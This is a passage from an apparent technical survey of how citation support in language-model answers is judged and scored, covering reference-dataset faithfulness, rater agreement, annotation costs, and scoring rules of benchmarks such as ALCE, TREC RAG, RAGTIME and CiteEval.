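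Other news datasets have the same problem. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in almost 77% of the reference summaries in XSum, and *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) gives this as a reason for not using that dataset. In an example from *FEQA* (2020), the source mentions only a "Ms Wood", while the reference summary identifies her as Leanne Wood, leader of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. This addition is true and would help most readers. A low attribution score for human-written texts therefore does not measure how many errors they contain.

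Even the better datasets have some of these additions. In QReCC, someone asked which musical includes the song "You'll Never Walk Alone", and the reference answer says it comes from Rodgers and Hammerstein's 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source passage, about Liverpool Football Club's supporters, names the musical but not the year. Rashkin and colleagues suspect that the writer saw the date somewhere else. ASQA's rule would have required the writer to paste in a second passage for the date.

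The explanation from instructions and incentives is plausible, but neither audit tests it directly. A direct test would have similar writers do the same task with and without an instruction to keep to the source. The four datasets also differ in other ways, including source length, which averages only 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) provides some further evidence. It reports that a set of high-quality human summaries was significantly more accurate than the references in another news dataset, XL-Sum. Language models scored the summaries, so this is weaker evidence than a human rating study. It does suggest that people can summarise an article faithfully, and that whether they do depends heavily on how a dataset's creators obtain the summaries.

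Higher scores don't necessarily mean better texts. MatchSum, which builds its summaries from sentences copied out of the article, had the highest score on CNN/DailyMail, 99.4%. BigBird, which composes its own sentences, scored 87.2%. On Wizard of Wikipedia, a version of T5 with controls that steer it towards the source scored 92.4%. Dziri and colleagues tested a similar system based on GPT-2 and found that 42.0% of its replies were supported but uncooperative. Most of these copied large parts of the source without fitting them to the conversation.

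Low scores for reference texts matter because researchers use these texts to train and score systems. A system trained on Wizard of Wikipedia learns from replies that mostly go beyond their sources. Dziri and colleagues found unsupported content in 81.2% of replies from a GPT-2 model trained on the dataset, compared with 62.0% of the human replies. Rashkin and colleagues found the opposite pattern with ordinary T5, which scored 39.8%, well above the references. Training on such texts evidently doesn't determine how a system will behave. However, a system that adds nothing to its source will differ from most of the references, so a score based on similarity to them may penalise it.

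### How far the raters agreed

Five raters judged each item because Rashkin and colleagues expected many borderline cases. On support, any two raters agreed 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the dataset. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because raters who say yes to nearly everything will often agree by chance. If two raters each say yes to nine in ten items at random, they will agree on about 82% of all items.

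Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if ratings had no connection to the items. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. In the example, chance alone would produce 18% disagreement, so raters who disagreed on 9% of items would have an alpha of 0.5.

When raters judged whether the source supported a text, alpha was 0.69 on CNN/DailyMail, 0.74 on ToTTo, 0.76 on QReCC and 0.79 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Rashkin and colleagues describe agreement in the study as moderate to high. Social scientists commonly want at least 0.80 before they rely on such data, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80, where all four results fall. Raters agreed less about whether they could understand the CNN/DailyMail summaries, where alpha was 0.46.

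Other teams have had both higher and lower agreement. The two linguists who worked for Dziri and colleagues reached 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure, but they were classifying short replies against very short sources. For *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for cited long answers to questions about images, pairs of graduate students scored answers for support, completeness and relevance. They agreed least on support, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.588. Kappa and alpha define chance agreement slightly differently, and the tasks differ, so small differences between these figures mean little.

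High agreement could also mean that the raters all made the same mistakes. In one of two checks for this by Rashkin and colleagues, a project lead from the annotation team re-examined a sample of the ratings and judged 96% to 99% of them to be of good quality. The 96% figure, for ToTTo, is probably the most representative, because the lead checked 26% of those ratings but only 4% to 7% of the others.

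The more informative check compared the raters with experts, two of the paper's own authors. The experts rated 50 examples from each of QReCC and CNN/DailyMail, first separately and then together until they reached a consensus. Individual raters agreed with the experts about support 86% of the time on CNN/DailyMail and 78% on QReCC, with alphas of 0.61 and 0.54. Alpha was −0.04, no better than chance, on whether the CNN/DailyMail summaries were understandable. The raters were more lenient than the experts, mostly when the text or the source was vague.

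On QReCC, most disagreements about support concerned names. One user asked about a charity that John Mayer works for, and the answer was that he created the Back to You fund in 2002. In the source, the sentence about the fund refers only to "Mayer". The raters accepted the answer, while the experts thought it unclear whether the source was about the same person. The experts' verdict seems harsh, because the source later mentions that the foundation auctions "exclusive john mayer items" such as guitar picks.

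The other published case is an answer that John Adams began reading law in 1756 under James Putnam, "a leading lawyer in Worcester". Again, the source sentence gives only the surname, although "John Adams" appears in a picture caption just before it. A better reason to reject this answer may be that the part of the source Rashkin and colleagues print doesn't describe Putnam as a leading lawyer or mention Worcester. Unless these details come later in the document, the raters overlooked an unsupported addition, which is a more serious mistake than assuming that Adams is John Adams.

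The raters were sometimes strict about names. Three of the five rejected an answer about an award won by Ann Veneman, for which the source called her only "she" and "Veneman". The published result is "not attributable", the same as for the answer about the Verve that all five rejected, but it would have been reversed if one of the three had accepted the answer.

A majority vote of five usually corrects one rater's slip or unusual reading. It can't correct a habit that most of the raters share, and these nine people worked in one team with the same training and feedback. The vote also doesn't settle which verdict is correct when readers reasonably differ over how much to assume. The definition of AIS appeals to a generic hearer, so the majority verdict is a sensible estimate of what careful readers would accept, but only for readers with this training. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that later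 users of the method could separate unanimous cases from contested ones, which would preserve information that the majority label discards.

Comparisons between systems are more reliable than the percentages themselves, as long as the raters are about equally lenient towards each system. Small differences still mean little, because with roughly 200 examples, sampling error alone is about five percentage points either way for the QReCC references and about seven for those in CNN/DailyMail. The QReCC references therefore can't be ranked against the best T5 systems, which scored within a point of them. The gap between 87.8% for QReCC and 15.6% for Wizard of Wikipedia is far too large to be explained by sampling error or a few disputed names.

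### What human checking costs

Raters became faster with practice. The average time to rate a conversational answer fell from 137 seconds at the start of the main study to 73 at the end. The average fell from 238 seconds to 194 for tables, and from 308 to 264 for news summaries. Rashkin and colleagues think the times differ between tasks mainly because of how much context a rater has to read.

At the raters' final speeds, collecting five ratings for each of 200 examples takes about 20 hours for a system that answers questions in conversation and about 73 hours for one that summarises news. These totals exclude training, in which pilot items took between five and eleven minutes each, partly because raters also wrote justifications. MAVIS used two raters per answer instead of five and paid each of them $1.50 an answer. Its three raters each judged 200 answers, so the main round covered 300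 answers and cost about $900.

Checking takes much more work in evaluations that compare many systems. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has its own trained assessors, but even they can't check everything. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which systems write cited answers of up to 400 words. Assessors checked only the first document cited for each sentence. This saves a lot of reading, but they will record no support for a sentence if the first document is irrelevant, even if the second supports it. In a separate part of the competition, on finding relevant documents, the assessors had time to judge only the three highest-priority submissions from each group. They judged 22 of the 105 topics, choosing them according to their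 own preferences.

RAGTIME, another TREC competition, asks systems to write cited reports from news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues needed 25,032 judgements, one for each pairing of a report sentence with a document it cites. At 73 seconds per judgement, the work would take about 509 hours with one assessor per pair, and more than 2,500 hours in total with five assessors per pair. The actual time is probably higher, since an assessor may have to read a whole article to judge one sentence, and must be able to read the article's language.

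The assessors completed 17,071 of these judgements. The other 7,961 were left undone because of an error in distributing the work, so Lawrie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to fill them in. All of these judgements concerned short reports, limited to 2,000 characters. The systems also wrote reports of up to 10,000 characters, but Lawrie and colleagues considered it "cost-prohibitive" to have people assess them and used an automatic scorer instead.

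## How benchmarks turn citations into scores

Each judgement about support covers one sentence and its sources. To compare systems, a benchmark has to combine thousands of these judgements into one or two numbers. It also needs rules for a source that supports only half a sentence, a sentence with three sources and a sentence with none. These rules differ between benchmarks, and a system's score can depend heavily on them.

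### Citation recall and citation precision

Most benchmarks build on two measures that Liu and colleagues defined for their audit of search products. Each sentence of an answer counts as one statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall but low precision, so both measures are necessary.

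To measure recall, annotators first exclude sentences that make no claim about the outside world, such as "Would you like to learn more?" They then apply the "according to" test to each remaining sentence, reading all of its cited pages together, and answer yes or no.

To measure precision, annotators label each citation as giving full, partial or no support. The formula is

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

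where N is the number of citations in the answer, T_fs is the number that fully support their statement, and T_ps is the number of partially supporting citations that earn credit. A partial citation earns credit if the statement's citations fully support it together and none of them does so alone. Liu and colleagues give the example "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels", with one page that mentions only cardiovascular health and another that mentions only cholesterol. Both citations count, because a system shouldn't lose marks for combining sources.

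The two measures are often combined into citation F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't make up for poor recall with excellent precision.

A sentence is a fairly coarse unit. "Cups can be made of glass or plastic" contains two claims, and each could have its own source. A citation at the end of a second sentence might also be meant to cover the first. Liu and colleagues left these cases to later work.

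### How ALCE automates the judgements

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that computes similar scores without annotators. It uses TRUE, an entailment model that is a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters. Given a premise and a hypothesis, TRUE outputs 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if not. In the formulas below, φ stands for this model, sᵢ for a statement and Cᵢ for the set of passages it cites.

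recall(sᵢ) = 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(concat(Cᵢ), sᵢ) = 1; otherwise 0

Here "concat" means that the program joins the cited passages into one text. The answer's citation recall is the average over its statements.

For precision, ALCE looks for irrelevant citations. A citation c is irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- (a) φ(c, sᵢ) = 0, meaning that the passage does not entail the statement by itself;
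- (b) φ(concat(Cᵢ without c), sᵢ) = 1, meaning that the other cited passages entail the statement without it.

A citation has a precision of 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0. The answer's citation precision is the average over its citations. A statement can have more citations than it needs, so two passages that each support the whole statement both score 1. Gao and colleagues allowed this because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

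The requirement that the statement have a recall of 1 is easy to overlook. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied ALCE's rules to 944 ASQA questions and found that the scoring code had omitted this requirement. The code credited any passage that supported a statement on its own, even if the cited passages together failed the entailment check. Correcting this lowered average precision from 0.56 to 0.51 and changed the scores of 98 questions.

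Such cases are odd, because adding a second passage does not remove the evidence in the first. Unless the passages contradict each other, a consistent judge who accepts the first alone should accept the two together. Mody's scorer cut off its input at 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which may have removed some of the evidence. The other cases are probably errors by the entailment model, which can be less accurate when given extra text.

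ALCE's precision rule usually gives the same result as the original definition it imitates, but the two differ when partial sources overlap. Suppose the sentence about cycling cites a third page, which also mentions only cholesterol. The original definition counts all three citations, but ALCE treats each cholesterol page as irrelevant because the other can replace it. Both pages score 0, so adding the third page lowers the sentence's precision from 2/2 to 1/3, although deleting both cholesterol pages would leave the cholesterol claim without a source.

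Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They found no existing model that could recognise partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. Their scorer therefore tends to give lower precision scores than people would.

### ALCE's questions and its tests for shortcuts

ALCE takes its questions from three datasets:

- ASQA supplies 948 ambiguous questions. Systems search a copy of Wikipedia from 20 December 2018, divided into 21 million passages.
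- QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films in which Gong Li appears. An average question has 13 correct items, and ALCE treats each item in a system's list as a statement. The corpus is the same copy of Wikipedia.
- ELI5 supplies "how" and "why" questions from Reddit. Its corpus is Sphere, a filtered copy of the web with 899 million passages.

Each passage is 100 words long, so that more fit into a model's input. A statement can cite up to three passages from anywhere in the corpus.

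Citation scores alone would reward a system that copied a passage and cited it, so ALCE also measures correctness and fluency. On ASQA, correctness is the share of the dataset's short answers that appear word for word in the system's answer. Fluency comes from MAUVE, an automatic comparison with human-written text. Gao and colleagues tested two ways of cheating on ASQA:

| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
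|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| The whole top-ranked passage | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| The passage's first two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

"Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations" concludes that ALCE is robust to these shortcuts, which is true as long as readers look at fluency, correctness and citation quality together. Copying the whole passage lowers correctness by only about five points, so mainly the fluency score exposes it. Copying two sentences produces text as fluent as ChatGPT's, so only the correctness score exposes it. Someone who compares systems by citation F1 alone could miss both shortcuts.

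### ALCE scores in 2023 and since

In the table's main ChatGPT set-up, the model received the five top-ranked passages, an instruction to cite them and two worked examples. Its recall and precision were 73.6 and 72.5 on ASQA, 51.1 and 50.0 on ELI5, and only 20.5 and 20.9 on QAMPARI. GPT-4 did not clearly do better, with lower recall (68.5) but higher precision (75.6) on ASQA. Training a model to follow instructions made a much larger difference. The original LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters had a recall of 10.6, compared with 51.1 for Vicuna, a version with this training.

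Two of the 2023 experiments show how far citation quality and correctness can diverge. In the first, ChatGPT answered ASQA's questions from memory, and a search program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. Correctness was about 38, only two points below the main set-up, but citation recall fell to 26.7. Gao and colleagues read the answers and found that many were correct but did not resemble any retrieved passage. In the second, they gave ChatGPT five passages chosen to contain as many of the correct short answers as possible. These passages raised correctness to 48.9 but barely changed citation recall, which was 74.5.

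These systems are now several generations old, but their scores still serve as baselines. *FineRef* (2026), which describes a method for correcting citation errors, uses the same entailment model and lists citation F1 scores on ASQA of 73.1 for ChatGPT and 71.9 for GPT-4. Small models trained for citation now seem to do better. *CAGE* (2026) reports a citation F1 of 83.9 on ASQA for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its scoring scheme is related to ALCE's but not identical, so the ten-point lead over ChatGPT is only a rough guide. The same model scores 40.5 on ELI5, which is evidently still difficult for models of this size.

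The choice of entailment model also affects the results. Mody reports a precision of 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model without special training in citation, using a much smaller entailment model than TRUE. The two numbers alone don't show how much of the gap between this score and ChatGPT's 72.5 (out of 100) is due to the system and how much to the scorer.

Scores also depend on which text the scorer treats as the source. Many systems shorten the retrieved passages before giving them to the language model. When Gao and colleagues replaced the passages with summaries, correctness on ASQA rose from 40.4 to 43.3, because more material fitted into the input, but citation recall fell from 73.6 to 68.9. Mody tested RECOMP, which summarises passages much more heavily, to about 8% of their length. Citation precision was 0.86 when the scorer compared the answers with the summaries, and 0.12 when it compared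 them with the original sentences. The second figure may be too low, because the summaries do not record which sentences they came from. The scorer had to search for a match, and it would miss a summary that accurately combined two sentences. But a reader who follows a citation expects to reach the original source, which may not support the answer even when the summary does.

### One answer under four rules

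The differences between scoring rules are easiest to see on a single answer. Suppose a system writes three sentences about cycling:

1. "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels." It cites passage A, which supports the first benefit, and passage B, which supports the second.
2. "Cycling to work is cheaper than driving." It cites passage C, which fully supports this, and passage D, which is about the Tour de France.
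3. "Most large cities now have bicycle lanes." It cites nothing.

Under Liu and colleagues' definitions, two of the three sentences are fully supported, so recall is 2/3. Passage C counts towards precision because it fully supports its sentence. A and B also count because each partly supports a sentence that they fully support together, so precision is 3/4.

ALCE gives the same result if its entailment model makes no mistakes. A and B together entail the first sentence, and removing either would break the entailment, so neither is irrelevant. C alone entails the second sentence. D alone does not, and the sentence is still entailed without it, so D scores 0 for precision. The third sentence has no citations, so it lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

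TREC's 2024 competition used a different rule. In Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, full support is worth 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. As in 2025, only the first citation of each sentence counted, although systems could give up to 20. In the example, A earns 0.5 and C earns 1, while the judge never looks at B or D:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 3/4

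weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 1/2

Precision divides by the number of citations judged, and recall by the number of sentences. If every sentence has a citation, the two are identical.

Precision is 3/4 under all three rules, but for different reasons. ALCE deducts a quarter because passage D is irrelevant. TREC ignores D and deducts a quarter because A supports only half of the first sentence. If the system had listed D before C, ALCE's scores would stay the same, but TREC's precision would fall to 1/4 and its recall to 1/6.

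RAGTIME, the TREC competition for multilingual reports, has the strictest rule. Lawrie and colleagues count a sentence as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own. The first sentence fails because A and B each support only part of it, the second fails because D doesn't fully support it, and the third fails because it has no citation. The score is 0 out of 3.

| Rule | Score over sentences | Score over citations |
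|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| ALCE | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| TREC 2024 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| RAGTIME | 0 | none |

Each rule encourages a different way of writing. ALCE and the original definitions reward systems that combine sources and leave out useless ones. TREC's rule rewards putting the best source first, and gives half credit to a sentence with one supported detail even if the rest is invented. Judges read only the first citation, so a system can add any number of useless ones after it without lowering its precision score, although Thakur and colleagues describe precision as a penalty for citing too much.

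RAGTIME's rule rewards short sentences with one good source each. If the system split its first sentence in two, cited A for one half and B for the other, and deleted D, its score would rise from 0 to 3/4 even though the reader would get the same information. Lawrie and colleagues give no credit for partial support because the label doesn't show which part of the sentence is unsupported. This is a reasonable concern, but the rule also rejects sentences whose sources together support every part.

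RAGTIME's 2025 results fit this pattern, though they don't prove that the rule caused it. In the multilingual task, human assessors gave the highest score, 0.643, to a run from a team whose short reports averaged one citation per sentence. A team that averaged more than three per sentence scored between 0.04 and 0.13. But that team also did badly on other measures, and a baseline with 1.7 citations per sentence scored 0.550.

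Like ALCE, RAGTIME needs a second measure to catch answers that are well supported but contain little information. It also scores how many of the important facts a report covers, counting a fact only if the sentence containing it has support. One English run had an automatic support score of 0.971 but covered under 1% of the facts, so its combined F1 was 0.017.

### Partial support in recent models

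How a benchmark treats partial support matters because current systems rarely cite something completely irrelevant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested fourteen language models on 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, which another model had generated from four clinical guidelines. Each tested model received relevant sections of the guidelines and had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim.

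They scored the answers in stages. A program checked whether each sentence that made a claim had a citation, and whether the quotation really appeared in the guideline. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported the claim fully, partially or not at all. The judge could see only the question, the claim and the quotation. In this table, each figure is a percentage of all the claims a model made:

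| Model | Has a genuine quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

The same answers get different scores depending on how partial support is counted. The first four models are within two points of one another if partial support counts, but GPT-5 mini's score is more than twice Claude Opus 5's if only full support does. Giving half credit for partial support, as TREC does, would put GPT-5 mini at about 89% and Claude Opus 5 at about 67%.

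The last column shows why the strict score is so low for some models. Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections each model had read for other quotations that would fully support its claims. For Claude Opus 5, this raised the share of claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims that had lacked full support, but the model had quoted too little of them. A benchmark that accepted the whole section as the source would presumably have given the model a much higher score.

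Which score is more useful depends on what the reader will do. A doctor who reads only the quotation needs it to cover the entire claim, including the dose and the type of patient, so the strict score suits them better. For someone willing to open the guideline, a partial quotation at least shows where to look. Zhang and colleagues report the stages separately, which is more informative than any single score. Their results show, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 often fails earlier, by misquoting the guideline or giving no citation.

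### Whether entailment is the right test

All of these rules assume that a citation is good if it supports its sentence. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CiteEval* that support is a poor proxy for citation quality, for three reasons.

A scorer that reads only the cited passages can't take into account whether the system had better ones available. A sentence about inertia can get full marks for citing a science-fiction film script, even if the search also found a physics textbook. ALCE also gives 0 to a passage cited alone that supports most but not all of a sentence, the same score as an irrelevant passage, even if the search found nothing better.

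Second, some sentences don't come from the retrieved passages. A system may repeat the question, draw a conclusion from its previous sentence, or state that it can't find an answer. ALCE gives a lower recall score when these sentences have no citations.

Third, a yes-or-no verdict leaves out other things readers care about, such as whether a source is credible or redundant.

To test a broader approach, Xu and colleagues built CiteBench, a benchmark with 3,948 questions from ASQA, ELI5 and two other collections. Annotators assessed 1,200 answers by four language models. For each sentence, they saw the question, the full answer and all ten retrieved passages, and worked in three steps:

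1. They decided where the sentence came from: the retrieved passages, the question, earlier sentences or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences from the passages, 87% of the total, went on to the next steps.
2. They listed the changes they would make to the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding a more credible one.
3. They rated the citations from 1 to 5.

Three people assessed each item independently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.98 for the first step and 0.77 for the ratings. The annotators gave 62% of the sentences the top rating.

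Xu and colleagues then automated the procedure with GPT-4o. In one version, the model lists its edits and assigns a rating. In another, a formula calculates the rating from the edits, with weights fitted to the human ratings. The final score, CiteEval-Auto, combines the two ratings. The table compares it with older scorers by Pearson correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

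| Scorer | Single sentences | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE's recall, with TRUE | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| AttrScore, with GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| LQAC recall, with GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CiteEval-Auto, with GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

CiteEval-Auto clearly predicts these ratings best, but the comparison favours it because it uses the same guidelines as the annotators, which include considering redundancy and credibility. The older scorers were designed to predict only whether sources support a sentence. Their low correlations show that support differs from this wider notion of quality, not that entailment models are bad at recognising support.

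The table also suggests that part of the problem is how people have implemented entailment. LQAC recall still measures whether the citations support the sentence, but it uses GPT-4o and gives full marks to sentences that need no citation. It closes well over half of the gap between ALCE's recall and CiteEval-Auto. The stronger model can't fully explain this, because AttrScore also uses GPT-4o and hardly improves on ALCE. AttrScore judges each citation separately, which penalises sentences that need two sources.

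Entailment models also vary a great deal. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) measured how often different scorers rank a supported sentence above an unsupported one. On one set of long answers, an ordinary entailment model did so 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while a checker built to compare claims with documents did so 85% of the time. A bad result from one entailment model is therefore weak evidence against the whole approach.

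A more serious objection to CiteEval is that it excludes from the score any claim that comes entirely from the model's own knowledge, on the grounds that no retrieved passage could support it. In one of its examples, an answer gives the molecular formula of phenol when the passages mention only its molar mass. The formula is correct, but the next claim from memory might not be, and a reader can't check either one. Liu and colleagues would count both as unsupported, which seems right if the purpose is to help readers verify an answer. Only 3.1% of the sentences in CiteBench came from the models' own knowledge, so the exclusion has little effect there, but it would matter more for a system that relied heavily on memory.

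The complaint about better sources is stronger, but it applies mostly to developers. Someone using a search product usually sees only the cited pages and can't tell that the system passed over a textbook. Xu and colleagues recognise that users have a different view, and offer two versions of their score, one covering every sentence that needs a citation and the other covering only sentences that have one. Llama 3 70B leads GPT-4o on the first version, 0.909 to 0.898, but trails it on the second, 0.926 to 0.949. The two versions differ much more for LongCite-8B, a model trained to write cited answers, which scores 0.559 on the first and 0.846 on the second because 45% of its sentences have no citation.

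It seems better to keep support as a separate score and add others for credibility and redundancy. From a single rating of 1 to 5, a developer can't tell whether a system cited a false source or merely a dull one. CiteEval's lists of suggested edits do contain that information, and they may be more useful than the rating. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly applied these edits, the citations' automatic scores rose for every model tested, although the edits came from the same scorer.

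### Scoring against a fixed list of passages

In some benchmarks, annotators list the correct passages for each question in advance, and a program checks whether a system cited them, without judging whether the cited passages support the system's claims. This check is inexpensive to run and gives the same score every time, but it assumes that the list is complete.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested this assumption on long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark lists a chart on page 7 as the only correct source, but the figure, 92%, also appears in the text of page 7 and in a chart and a sentence on page 34. The program marks a system wrong for citing page 34, even though that page supports the answer.

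In the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had an exact copy of a necessary fact outside the list. In MMDocRAG, 28.1% did. Claude, a language model, labeled these copies, and two people independently checked 60 of the questions. They confirmed most of the copies and found a few that Claude had missed, so the true rates may be closer to a third.

Yuan and colleagues then rescored 91 published sets of answers to MMDocRAG, giving systems credit for valid copies. Among the 65 stronger systems, 11.4% of pairs changed order. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th.

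Most of the change in ranking came from the way the original score handled recall. Surprisingly, accepting wrongly rejected citations hardly changed the ranking. In 46% of the questions, the official list included two passages that gave the same fact, and a system had to cite both for full marks. This favoured systems that cited many passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini, which also fell by about ten places, cited around five passages per question, while the trained Qwen models cited two or fewer. With a fixed list, a system can therefore lose marks for citing one sufficient source, which is often what a reader would prefer.

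Both methods ranked the systems in a broadly similar order and put the same one first, so an incomplete fixed list may be good enough for a rough comparison of systems that differ greatly. The cheap alternatives that Yuan and colleagues tried also had problems. When they searched for the key numbers and phrases, only 21% of the matching passages established the fact. Two small open models did better as judges, but one missed about half of the copies that restated a chart in words or words as a chart, and the other missed about a quarter.

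Yuan and colleagues recommend listing every passage that establishes each fact and asking systems to cite any one of them. This would remove the reward for citing duplicates, but it would be a huge job for a corpus the size of Wikipedia. ALCE avoids the problem by accepting any passage that its entailment model classifies as sufficient, though that model's mistakes then affect the scores. A benchmark could also combine the two methods, accepting listed passages automatically and sending only unlisted ones to a judge. The judge's mistakes would then affect only the unlisted passages, where the list is least reliable.

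## Whether automatic judges agree with human judges

Automatic citation scores are useful only if the program's labels for support roughly match those a careful person would give. Researchers test this by giving the same citations to people and to an automatic judge, which may be an entailment model such as TRUE or a general language model with written instructions. They can then compare the labels for single citations or the resulting rankings of systems. Automatic judges have generally matched people much better on the rankings than on single citations.

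### Agreement on labels and on rankings

The usual measure of agreement on labels is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items that both judges label the same way. The chance term, pₑ, is the share they would label the same way if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

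Suppose two judges agree on 86 of 100 citations. If each accepts half of the citations, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is 0.72. If each accepts 90, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is only 0.22. In the second case, each judge rejects ten citations but they have only three rejections in common, so someone looking for bad citations would get quite different lists from the two judges.

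For rankings, the usual measure is Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 0.8 means that the two rankings agree about 90% of the pairs.

An automatic judge can mislabel many individual citations and still rank systems correctly. If it overrates every system by about the same amount, the order doesn't change. If it wrongly accepts some citations and wrongly rejects about as many others, the mistakes cancel out in the average. A correct ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two very different systems. But a program that deletes unsupported sentences from an answer needs correct individual labels, as does a reader who sees a "verified" mark beside a citation.

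### ALCE's validation and AttributionBench

To validate ALCE, Gao and colleagues hired workers through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, at an average of $20 an hour. The workers judged answers to 100 questions sampled from ASQA and ELI5. The answers came from ChatGPT, the much weaker Vicuna, and a version of ChatGPT that wrote several answers and kept the best.

ALCE's entailment model agreed with human workers on 85.1% of citation recall decisions (kappa 0.698) and 77.6% of citation precision decisions (kappa 0.525). Agreement on precision was lower mostly because the workers could recognise partial support and the model could not. The workers accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant.

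The automatic and human total scores for each system were much closer than one would expect from these labels. For ordinary ChatGPT and Vicuna, they differed by about two points at most, on both datasets and both measures. ALCE also ranked the three systems in the same order as the workers did. That order was easy to get right, though, because Vicuna was more than 20 points behind ChatGPT.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, tested judges on a wider range of material by combining seven collections of human-labelled citations, including ExpertQA and the audit of search products by Liu and colleagues. Each test set had equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, so guessing would be right about half the time. They trained some judges on four of the collections and used the other three only for testing.

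The judges included AttrScore, a family of models that Yue and colleagues built in 2023 by training on related tasks such as fact-checking and summarisation. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the supported and unsupported labels.

| Judge | The four collections also used for training | The three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE, as used by ALCE | 72.2 | 80.5 |
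| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 68.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 73.3 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5, after training | 77.7 | 81.9 |
| AttrScore, after training | 77.7 | 84.2 |

Larger models had no clear advantage. The subject mattered more. No judge scored above 62 on ExpertQA, where specialists had asked difficult questions from their own work, but several scored over 80 on the search-product answers.

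Li and colleagues read 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes and attributed 66% of them to details that the model had overlooked or misread. In one case the evidence described a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime", and GPT-3.5 accepted the claim that he became a traitor. They also told the model to check every factual detail, but this mainly replaced one kind of error with another, as the model accepted fewer bad citations and rejected more good ones.

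Another 26.8% of the mistakes occurred because the model received only an excerpt of the web page, while the human annotators had often read the whole page. Some of these mistakes may therefore be reasonable decisions about the excerpt, and the published scores may understate how well the automatic judges did.

One example shows how hard it is to establish the right label. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the excerpt, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in "the finals" since a match 24 years earlier. GPT-3.5 miscalculated the year as 1994 and rejected the claim. The annotator had labeled the claim "attributable", which Li and colleagues consider a mistake because they argue that nobody could reach that verdict from the excerpt. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the excerpt lacks only the name of the tournament.

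### GPT-4o and human assessors at TREC 2024

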